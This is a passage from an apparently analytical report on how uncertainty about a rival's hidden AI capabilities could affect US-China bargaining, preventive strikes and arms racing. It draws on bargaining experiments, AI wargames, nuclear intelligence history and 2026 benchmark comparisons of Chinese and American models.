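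Other theorists had studied models in which states choose how much to arm before they negotiate. They singled out a mediator who hides information as the only institution that could settle disputes without encouraging states to build up their forces. Casella and colleagues advise caution about that conclusion because hiding information failed in the laboratory.

Mediators have done better in other experiments. Casella and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues in which only one side had private information. When a mediator sometimes garbled the messages, the messages sent were more truthful and the players earned moderately more. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux had participants bargain after a task in which it was unclear whether effort or luck had decided who did better. Mediation did not systematically raise the rate of agreement.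 Their preliminary results suggest that it helped people who trusted the mediator, though such people may be easier to bargain with anyway. It is hard to think of a mediator whom the United States and China would both trust with accurate information about their best AI systems.

### When only one side knows the size of the prize

Casella's players always knew how much they were dividing. In talks about sharing AI, the leading state may know much better than the lagging one what the technology is worth. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) studied this kind of imbalance in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, with 110 participants at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles.

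The prize in each round was a whole number of dollars from one to six, with every value equally likely. Only one player in each pair knew the amount. The two bargained for ten seconds over how much the uninformed player would receive. Either could move an offer on the screen at any time, and they had a deal if their offers stayed matched for a second and a half. Without a deal, both got nothing. Each person played 120 rounds and was paid for a random 15 percent of them, plus $5.

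An informed player has a reason to pretend that the prize is small. In theory, low offers must therefore be more likely to fail, since otherwise nobody would admit to a large prize. Suppose the prize is $4 and an equal split is certain to go through, so the informed player gets $2. By claiming the prize is $3, that player could pay only $1.50 and keep $2.50. If deals over a $3 prize succeed 80 percent of the time, the bluff yields $2 on average, the same as admitting the prize is $4.

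This reasoning does not fix every deal rate, so Camerer and colleagues worked out two versions. One favours making as many deals as possible, and the other favours equal splits. The players' results can be set beside both:

| Prize | Rounds with a deal | Prediction favouring deals | Prediction favouring equal splits | Uninformed player's average share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | 40% | 29% | $0.63 |
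| $2 | 48% | 60% | 43% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 54% | 80% | 57% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 69% | 100% | 71% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 73% | 100% | 86% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% | $2.13 |

The theory correctly predicts that deals become steadily more common as the prize grows, but it overestimates how often large prizes lead to a deal. Both versions predict that talks over $6 never fail, yet nearly one round in five ended without a deal. A later experiment in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replicated earlier findings.

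Fairness seems to have mattered as well as strategy. About half of the deals over prizes of $4 or less were equal splits. When the prize was $5 or $6, the most common outcome gave the uninformed player $2, but many pairs still split the money equally.

Informed players benefited from knowing the size of the prize only when it was large. When they reached a deal over a $6 prize, they kept $3.87 on average. With a $1 prize, they kept only 37 cents, less than their uninformed partners, and most rounds ended without a deal. Informed players with the small prize would have gained from a way to prove how little there was to divide. If AI talks worked similarly, they would be most likely to fail when the leading state had little to share and could not prove it. The analogy is limited because players who failed to agree got nothing, whereas a state that walks away from AI talks can continue to race.

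More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds. Bargainers who can see a clock can wait until the end, but rival states do not know how long they have before one of them builds transformative AI. Diplomats who delay in the same way may miss their chance to make a deal.

Camerer and colleagues also trained a statistical model on how players changed their offers early in a round. It predicted failures about as accurately as the hidden prize did, and combining the two improved the predictions further. An outsider who knows neither side's secrets might therefore be able to tell from the course of negotiations that they are heading for failure.

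Bargaining can also fail without secrecy, because players disagree about what is fair. Camerer and colleagues describe older experiments by Alvin Roth and others in which 10 to 20 percent of negotiations failed even though theory predicted that none would. Often one player thought equal points were fair and the other wanted equal money. States sharing AI could similarly disagree about whether to equalise access to models, computing power or income.

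How players communicate also affects how often they disagree. In earlier experiments where both sides had private information, people who could talk face to face or write freely disagreed less often than theory predicted. Results were closer to the theory when each player could make only one offer. Casella's players could choose from only three messages, and Camerer's could only move a marker on a screen. Experienced diplomats with months to talk might do better than either group. They would also be negotiating over survival instead of a few dollars, and a laboratory can't reproduce those stakes.

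### Racing teams in Intelligence Rising

Wargames give players a richer situation and far more freedom. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, usually with two teams playing states and two playing technology companies. On each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose up to two other actions before learning what the others have done. These actions can be almost anything. The teams have budgets and scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. A team can keep its research or actions secret, and the facilitator then works out the results in private.

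*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, students, AI companies and insurers. These usually had 8 to 12 players. Some players had expert knowledge of AI in 39 of the 43 games, and in at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance.

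Almost half of the games were in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States. None of the games held in person took place in China. The Chinese team's actions may therefore reflect how people elsewhere imagine the Chinese government more than what it would do.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level in the game. The developers said this concern had been rising over time. They also found that companies often stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, hiding the very facts a worried government would want to know. Other recurring themes were the importance of cybersecurity, strains on international agreements, and sudden crises that change the course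 of a game.

The attacks resemble the preventive strikes in the models. They also fit the AI race experiment mentioned in the first section, in which participants who fell behind became more willing to develop AI unsafely. But the games do not show whether secrecy caused the attacks. A team may attack because it overestimates the leader's progress, or because it has judged that progress correctly and fears what will follow. More openness would help only in the first case. To tell the two apart, the organisers would have needed to run some games in which every team could see the others' research.

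The way the findings were collected is another weakness. The three facilitators who ran the games had also helped design them, and they wrote up the results with a colleague. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, ranking how prominent certain themes had been, including military action and espionage. For the study, each facilitator listed answers to three broad questions, and the group then sorted the answers into clusters. This is a reasonable way to gather expert impressions, but it does not measure how often a losing government attacked. The facilitators had also been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

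Some findings follow partly from the rules. The facilitators report that in most games, companies' progress outran the governments' ability to plan for it, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players' own contribution was failing to act in time, so the result is informative, but less so than it first appears. The outcome of an attack also depended on the facilitator's judgement, and players who expect force to succeed will use it more. The facilitators acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

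### Judging claims that nobody can check

In exercises at RAND, players take the role of a government that must act on uncertain claims. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which players consider a Chinese "moonshot" programme in AI. They then learn that a leading American company wants direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents artificial general intelligence. The participants found that they had to judge whether the technical claims behind such announcements were true. They concluded that the United States needed more capacity to understand frontier AI, both at home and abroad.

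The bargaining models treat a state as a single player that knows its own type. Here, the government was unsure even of its own country's position, and its main source was a company with a financial reason to exaggerate. Washington would first have needed its own way to check the company's claim, which an agreement to exchange information with Beijing would not have provided.

Another RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, opens with a massive cyberattack that the American government cannot confidently trace to anyone. Players act as senior national security officials advising the president on how to respond. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants. Repeating it helps distinguish one group's quirks from reactions many groups share, but four runs are too few to estimate how common any reaction is. If 30 percent of groups would choose to attack, there is a 24 percent chance that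 none of the four would do so.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of the value of a game run only once or twice lies in how and why players reach their decisions, which makes the discussion afterwards essential. On that view, the most useful result from Two Moonshots is that participants noticed how much depended on claims they could not verify, and what they decided to do about it matters less.

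War on the Rocks also describes analytic wargames, which are designed like experiments, with controlled conditions and many repetitions. A game of this kind could test directly whether hidden capability leads to attacks. Half of the groups would see their rival's true progress, and the other half would see only rumours and intelligence reports. If governments attacked in 20 percent of the open games and 40 percent of the secretive ones, the organisers would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total of 160 is nearly four times as many games as the Intelligence Rising study covers. AI systems could replace some human players and make that many games practical, but researchers would first have to show that the systems behave enough like the officials they stand in for.

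## Historical cases and statistics on misjudged rivals

Nuclear weapons programs provide the best historical record of how well governments judge a rival's hidden technology. Most countries that tried to build nuclear weapons kept the work secret, and archives and inspectors later revealed much of the truth. Governments both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' programs, and some of those errors contributed to arms build-ups or war.

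### How often intelligence agencies were wrong

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) compares US intelligence estimates with what historians now know about 17 cases in which a country pursued nuclear weapons. The agencies correctly judged the nature and timing of three programmes (China, Pakistan and Brazil). They underestimated five (the Soviet Union, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea, and Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War) and overestimated nine (Germany, France, India, South Africa, Argentina, Libya, North Korea, Iran, and Iraq before the 2003 invasion). Koch's *Weapons grade* describes an earlier count by Montgomery that also had nine overestimates, among 16 countries.

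Montgomery and Mount conclude that the agencies have a poor record and tend to overestimate. But their standard was strict. They count the estimate for France as an overestimate because it said a test would be possible by November 1959, and France tested its first bomb three months later. The sample is also small. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least nine of the 14 errors would be overestimates about one time in five.

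Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion after several years in government archives. Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. The two studies also disagree about Pakistan, whose programme Bollfrass says was underestimated.

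The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount give one verdict for each of their 17 cases, whereas Bollfrass gives an accuracy rate for estimates, some of which may have been easy to get right. Suppose 10 countries in 100 have a secret programme. An agency that always reported "no programme" would be right 90 percent of the time and would miss all ten. An essay published by the CIA objects to overall accuracy scores for this reason, comparing them to the batting average of a professional baseball team playing amateurs. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (Friedman 2013) points out that American intelligence agencies have not systematically scored their own estimates, so every error rate depends on an outsider's choice of what to include.

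*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) takes a narrower question, whether American analysts correctly judged which countries wanted nuclear weapons. It scores 199 judgements from 1957 to 1966 and finds that nearly 80 percent were correct. The average hides a large improvement, which the study's online appendix sets out in detail:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that proved correct | 49% | 87% |
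| Predictions of proliferation that proved correct | 44% | 84% |
| Predictions of no proliferation that proved correct | 64% | 88% |
| Outcomes forecast as certain that occurred | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

In the 1950s, analysts repeatedly credited Sweden, Canada, Japan and other friendly countries with nuclear ambitions they did not have. Later judgements were more accurate, but better technology does not seem to explain the improvement. The first American spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they photographed other countries' nuclear programmes, and pictures reveal little about intentions. One study concludes that analysts learned from their early failures. Another 54 judgements were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might".

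Officials are also too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, finds that they share the general public's biases in judging uncertainty, despite strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The models in the preceding sections assume that a state weighs evidence correctly, so they may understate how often a real government would act on weak evidence.

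### Six misjudged or hidden programmes

Error rates do not show what governments did with their mistaken beliefs. The best-known cases are:

| Case | What others believed | What was true | What the state showed or hid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1939–45 | It might build the first atomic bomb | It had no large bomb project after 1942 | It kept its research secret | The United States built the bomb |
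| Soviet Union, 1949 | Its first bomb would probably come in 1953 | It tested one in August 1949 | It hid its progress | A race for the hydrogen bomb |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Much of the American public assumed the United States was ahead | Soviet rockets could reach orbit | It gave a public demonstration | More American spending on missiles, space and science |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles | In 1961 it had about 4, against about 40 American ones | Khrushchev boasted of mass production | A large American build-up |
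| South Africa, 1970s to 1993 | It might be developing a bomb | It built six and later dismantled them | It avoided confirming or denying the programme | Diplomatic pressure, but no attack |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | It had active weapons programmes | It had ended its nuclear programme | It obstructed inspectors for years | An invasion |

These cases are famous partly because someone was badly wrong or because the consequences were large. They can show how a misjudgement affected events, but they provide little evidence of how often misjudgements are harmless.

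### The German bomb

Fear of Germany helped start the American bomb project, but the project continued after the fear had gone. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, and German physicists went on with small-scale reactor research. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed.

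*Book Review Roundtable*, introduced by Jackson, discusses Vince Houghton's history *The Nuclear Spies*. Houghton considers American intelligence on Germany immensely successful because General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled it centrally. But according to the roundtable, Groves also played down evidence that Germany had no significant nuclear programme. Accurate intelligence can fail to change policy, particularly if the person who receives it also runs a project justified by the threat.

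Emery-Xu and colleagues use this history to illustrate how uncertainty about a rival can lead a state to put speed before safety. Their example is the concern Edward Teller raised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The dates do not fit this example well, because Germany surrendered in May 1945, nearly ten weeks before the first test. Uncertainty about a German bomb therefore cannot explain why the Americans accepted whatever risk remained in July.

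They also quote Albert Einstein as later writing to President Roosevelt that, had he known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Roosevelt died in April 1945 and their source is a 1947 *Newsweek* article, so Einstein cannot have written this to him. Still, his regret suggests that better information in 1939 could have delayed the project's start. By late 1944, however, the United States had other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war with Japan and the bomb's value after the war. The race models leave out the possibility of other reasons because their states value the technology only for the advantage of winning over losing, and those payoffs never change.

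### The Soviet bomb

American leaders, by contrast, underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date, Groves predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement. The Soviets first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, but a CIA memorandum from 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

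Houghton blames this failure on an intelligence effort that had lost its central direction after the war. Soviet spies, meanwhile, had given Moscow detailed information about the American design. The two sides' uncertainty therefore differed greatly, and the usual comparison between private and public information cannot capture this difference.

In November 1947, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, overstated Soviet progress by announcing that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist. Moscow could have made this claim whether or not it was true, and it did little to change American estimates. Ignoring it left Washington with a forecast that put the first Soviet bomb too late.

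Bas and Coe suggest that the late forecast may have made a preventive war less likely. Washington knew that a Soviet programme existed and was uncertain only about its progress. In June 1946, Truman wrote a private note about building up a stock of bombs and dropping "one on Stalin", but he never acted on it.

The forecast's effect is hard to establish from a single case. Bas and Coe acknowledge that other accounts stress that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to starting one. Either reason could have restrained Truman even if the forecast had been right. The United States did not attack after the test. It expanded its arsenal in response and, in January 1950, decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

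### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal, which made the launch a very clear case of verifiable disclosure. American intelligence had thought a launch might come that year, but the public had not expected one. Within a year, the United States had created a civilian space agency and a military research agency, and Congress had passed a large programme to support science education.

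Sputnik's proof of Soviet strength therefore intensified the competition, as the race models predict when a state learns that its rival is closer than it thought. But Sputnik proved only that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, not how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how quickly its factories could make more. Khrushchev exploited this gap by falsely claiming that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles, which Sputnik made easier to believe.

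American intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1961 greatly exaggerated the Soviet missile force. Khrushchev's boasts and Soviet secrecy were part of the reason, but so were the analysts' assumptions. British analysts worked from similar, and possibly the same, raw intelligence but made different assumptions, which led to more accurate estimates of intercontinental missiles, though they did rather poorly on shorter-range ones. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes many American errors in this period to analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders would choose as Americans would. These analysts thought it natural that a country able to build hundreds of missiles would do so.

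American analysts also leaned towards the worst plausible case. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's history of its analysis of the Soviet Union, says the analysts believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Suppose analysts think a rival probably has about 50 missiles, with a 10 percent chance that it has more than 200. If they consider missing a real missile nine times as harmful as counting one that doesn't exist, the best single figure to report is 200.

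This reasoning assumes the rival's plans are fixed. According to the same history, analysts hardly ever considered whether Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to American ones. When each side plans against an exaggerated estimate of the other, both may build weapons that make those estimates accurate.

Satellite photographs settled the argument over which side had more missiles in 1961, and in October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. The error had lasting effects even after it was corrected. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, whose bluff about Soviet missile strength had failed, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 to improve his position and also to protect the Cuban government.

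American spy planes found those missiles before they were ready to fire, which gave President Kennedy time to demand their removal. But the United States did not know that the island also had operational tactical nuclear missiles, or that it held more than 40,000 Soviet troops. Kennedy's advisers were considering an invasion, which the tactical weapons would have made far more dangerous but could not deter while the Americans were unaware of them.

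*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how American estimates came to portray the Soviet Union as preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Moscow denied that it was modernising its missiles to gain a military advantage, but these denials, like Khrushchev's earlier boasts, were cheap talk and had virtually no effect on the American debate.

### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. In 1977, a Soviet satellite found a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and South Africa called off a planned test under pressure from both superpowers. The government planned to reveal the bombs if an invasion threatened, first privately to Western governments and then in public, to draw those governments into defending it. The country had dismantled the bombs by the time President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993.

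International inspectors then had to determine whether South Africa had kept anything back. The government gave them access to its sites and years of production records, and they found no sign that it had. A state can therefore prove that it has disarmed, but South Africa was unusually cooperative. Montgomery and Mount count South Africa among the overestimates even though its programme was real, so not all nine of their overestimates were false alarms.

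Iraq could not convince its enemies that it had disarmed. Its nuclear programme had grown largely in secret after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret effort to build a bomb. American intelligence underestimated that effort, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 war.

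Cullen Nutt, in *Proof of the Bomb* (2019), finds that analysts demand less evidence of a weapons programme after their agency has missed one, and more after it has raised a false alarm. American analysts, who had overestimated Iraq's programmes in 2003, were cautious about signs of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israeli analysts, who had underestimated Libya's programme, firmly concluded sooner that Syria was building a reactor, and Israel bombed it that September.

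In 2004, Charles Duelfer's official report on Iraqi weapons found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that Saddam wanted to preserve doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. This looks like the ambiguity in Baliga and Sjöström's model, although here the doubt meant to deter Iran also alarmed another enemy.

Braut-Hegghammer's later article *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on Iraqi records, questions how deliberate the ambiguity was. Iraq had lied to inspectors in the early 1990s, so each later admission proved it had cheated and made its remaining claims less believable. Officials also feared punishment for revealing too much or too little, and Saddam could not fully control them. On this account, Iraq's mixed signals came partly from a disorganised government, whereas the bargaining models assume that each state chooses its signals as a single player.

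Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. US officials had come to see the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, so Iraq had almost no way to prove that it had no such programme.

Debs and Monteiro use the invasion to illustrate the published version of their model, *Known Unknowns*. They find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. The threat of attack usually deters an easy target from starting a programme, so an attacker will usually find nothing. In the earlier example of a secret AI project, two-thirds of strikes hit a laggard with no project. If the leader lost 10 points by striking instead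 of 20, the laggard would invest one-sixth of the time, and five-sixths of strikes would be mistakes.

Better information might still not have prevented the invasion. Ahsan Butt argues in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019) that Washington mainly wanted to demonstrate its power after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If he is right, uncertainty about Iraq's weapons made the war easier to justify but was not its main cause.

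### Uncertainty and war in larger samples

Statistical studies avoid some of the problems of famous cases by comparing many pairs of states, most of which did not fight. Their main difficulty is that nobody recorded how uncertain each government was.

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used the balance of observable power to study uncertainty about what an opponent would accept. Reed's theoretical and statistical results indicate that this uncertainty is greatest when two states are about equally powerful, which makes militarised conflict more likely. That would put close AI rivals at higher risk of conflict as well as of accidents.

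The result depends on using equal power as a proxy for uncertainty, but equal states might fight more often for other reasons, such as neither being able to intimidate the other. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* argues that the balance of power and similar measures are imprecise and theoretically unsuitable proxies for uncertainty. It also predicts that, on average, states are more careful when a war's outcome is harder to foresee.

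The two arguments may concern different kinds of uncertainty, both of which are present in AI competition. Two governments may both hesitate if they know that luck will largely decide a war, because neither has a secret reason for confidence. They may both demand too much if each knows something encouraging that the other does not.

Measures of power are also imperfect. A widely used index of national capabilities includes military spending, but that figure is missing for about 14 percent of country-years between 1816 and 2001. Leaders often have reason to hide what they spend, so the gaps may be most common where private information matters most.

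Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances as a more direct measure of hidden capabilities. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent thinks, and historians can often identify the alliance long afterwards. Their 2016 article, as summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, concludes that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent expects. Both sides then expect to do well in a war, and Bas and Schub consider this mutual optimism a significant cause of conflict.

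Fey and Ramsay's test shows why secret allies make peace harder to guarantee when rivals don't expect them. Suppose two equal rivals would each win a war half the time, and a secret ally raises a state's chance to 0.7 unless its rival also has one. If a state with an ally sees a 20 percent chance that its rival has one too, it expects to win with probability 0.66. When both states have secret allies, their expectations add up to 1.32. If war destroys 0.2 of the prize, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when that sum is above 1.2. If secret allies were common and each state put the chance at 60 percent, the sum would be 1.16, and some procedure could guarantee peace.

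Like a secret ally, an unreleased AI model adds to a state's strength without its rival's knowledge. But an alliance is a definite agreement whose value its members can usually estimate, whereas a government may not know how much military advantage its best AI system would provide.

### When states attack a rival's programme

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied when states attacked or considered attacking another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. These factors concern how threatening a successful programme would be, so they correspond more to the size of the loss in the strike condition than to the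 quality of the attacker's information.

Attacks are rare, so the study also counts cases in which governments considered attacking but did not. This provides more data, but a plan that officials rejected may have different causes from a bombing raid. Including such plans may also bias the sample, because historians find them more easily in countries with open archives.

States with good information about a rival's weapons programme have often chosen not to attack. A CIA article on intelligence and proliferation reports that once the North Korean, Israeli, Indian and Pakistani programmes were well under way, policymakers concluded that they had no strong means of stopping them. In those cases, a strike's chance of success or its likely consequences mattered more than what the government knew.

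Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a later model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives imperfect evidence about a rival's progress towards a weapon. In that model, the estimated time until the weapon is complete predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. This fits the American response to the Soviet programme in the 1940s, and it suggests that rival states would need to be especially careful with claims about when they will reach transformative AI.

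### Why AI may be harder to judge

Bollfrass's archival research suggests that nuclear programmes are harder to assess accurately when they are large and complex, or when they also produce civilian energy. Programmes that relied heavily on imports were also harder to judge, even though one might expect foreign purchases to leave a trail. Collecting more information did not seem to solve the problem. AI shares several of the features that made these programmes hard to assess.

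Stricter international rules on nuclear programs tended to produce better intelligence. Even when inspectors checked only the accounts of declared sites, their presence made secret work harder to conceal. Formal commitments were also useful. Analysts paid attention to which restrictions a government refused to accept, since a refusal suggested which options it wanted to keep, though they did not simply believe its promise to avoid nuclear weapons. Negotiations over AI could be similarly revealing, even if they failed to produce an agreement.

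Physical evidence eventually corrected several of the nuclear errors. American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, and satellites could photograph missile launchers. There is no comparable sign that a state has built transformative AI unless it uses or demonstrates the system. Counting data centres also reveals less than counting missiles, because a better algorithm can change what an existing data centre can do.

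Even clear satellite images can mislead people who already expect to see something in them. In 2001, the London *Sunday Times* reported that Iraq had secretly tested a nuclear bomb in 1989. An academic expert identified a tunnel, a railway and a sensitive military zone in commercial satellite images, all matching an informant's account. A former nuclear inspector later showed that the supposed tunnel was farmland, the railway was a paved road, and the military zone was an ordinary ammunition store. Seismic records also contradicted the story.

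American analysts improved after 1958 because they could compare dozens of forecasts with what countries did. Agreements can build a similar record. Kaplow (2022) argues that states comply with security institutions only as long as they expect others to comply, and that an institution's track record helps resolve their uncertainty about whether others will. An AI agreement would begin without such a record. Analysts also have only a few leading AI states to learn from, and a government that misjudges its rival's progress toward transformative AI may not get another chance to forecast it.

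## What states can observe of each other's AI in 2025 and 2026

American officials can test a new Chinese AI model within about a week of its release, yet 2026 estimates of China's lag ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months. In the earlier example, an error of about six months could destroy the sharing deal. The two governments would therefore struggle to agree on how far behind China is, even if neither tried to mislead the other.

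### Four ways to estimate the gap

Many estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI compare scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The research institute Epoch AI combines many scores into an index, while Stanford University (reported in Business Today, 2026) and Bloomberg Intelligence (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026) express the gap as a percentage. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, published a later figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

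The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company also known as Zhipu.

Other analysts count computing power, as in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), or rely on their own judgement. The newsletter Interconnects revised its estimate in July, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model.

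| Method | Period | Estimated American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of public benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Difference in benchmark scores | March 2026 | 2.7% | Business Today |
| Difference in benchmark scores | June 2026 | 6% | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
| Difference in benchmark scores | October 2026 | About 3% | China Daily |
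| Government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Government test of GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 in cyber tasks | CAISI |
| Spending on computing power | 2025 | Anthropic spent over 10 times as much as Zhipu and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined | Epoch AI |
| Expert judgement | July 2026 | Perhaps 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9 | Interconnects |

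The percentages look small partly because many of the tests have become too easy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and three leading American models on the same problems, with these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Public software test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
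| Private software test (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's software (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test would show almost no gap between them even if one were much more capable. An average that includes many such tests understates how far the weaker model trails on hard problems.

Private tests also give different results from public ones. CAISI wrote the PortBench test and has not published it, so developers cannot have trained their models on its answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai may still have reported its results accurately, since CAISI reproduced the company's scores on two public tests.

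Estimates in months have a different weakness, because they depend on how fast the leader is improving. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index in November 2025, 9 points below Google's best model that month. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 nearly seven months earlier. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by 8 points on average, which corresponds to only four months. The comparison is rough because some open-weight models are not Chinese. But it suggests that a laggard's delay in months can shrink because the leader is improving faster, even when the gap in points has barely changed.

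The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to what it can do. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. R1 still came close to o1 on some benchmarks. A developer can save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

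The methods can give very different results for a single model, as they did for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap with the US at a couple of weeks. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

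British and American government testers then assessed the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The testers could run only a few of their usual tests, so their overall estimate is less certain than for other models. These results still matter more than a chatbot ranking to a government that fears an attack on its networks.

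### Who can see more

The United States can probably judge released Chinese models better than China can judge American ones. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers, without needing permission. The best American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through online services with the companies' safeguards switched on. CAISI tested these models with many of those safeguards off to measure the most they could do.

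Epoch's estimates of training compute are also more certain for Chinese models than for American ones. It labels its figures for DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 "confident" and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 "speculative", and it has no figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This American advantage in information may not last. Epoch notes that Alibaba, another leading Chinese developer, has shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

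### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Before January 2025, few people outside the field expected a Chinese company to come close to the best American models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes an earlier Chinese lag of up to five years. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January. R1 works through a problem at length before answering, an approach OpenAI had introduced with o1 only months earlier.

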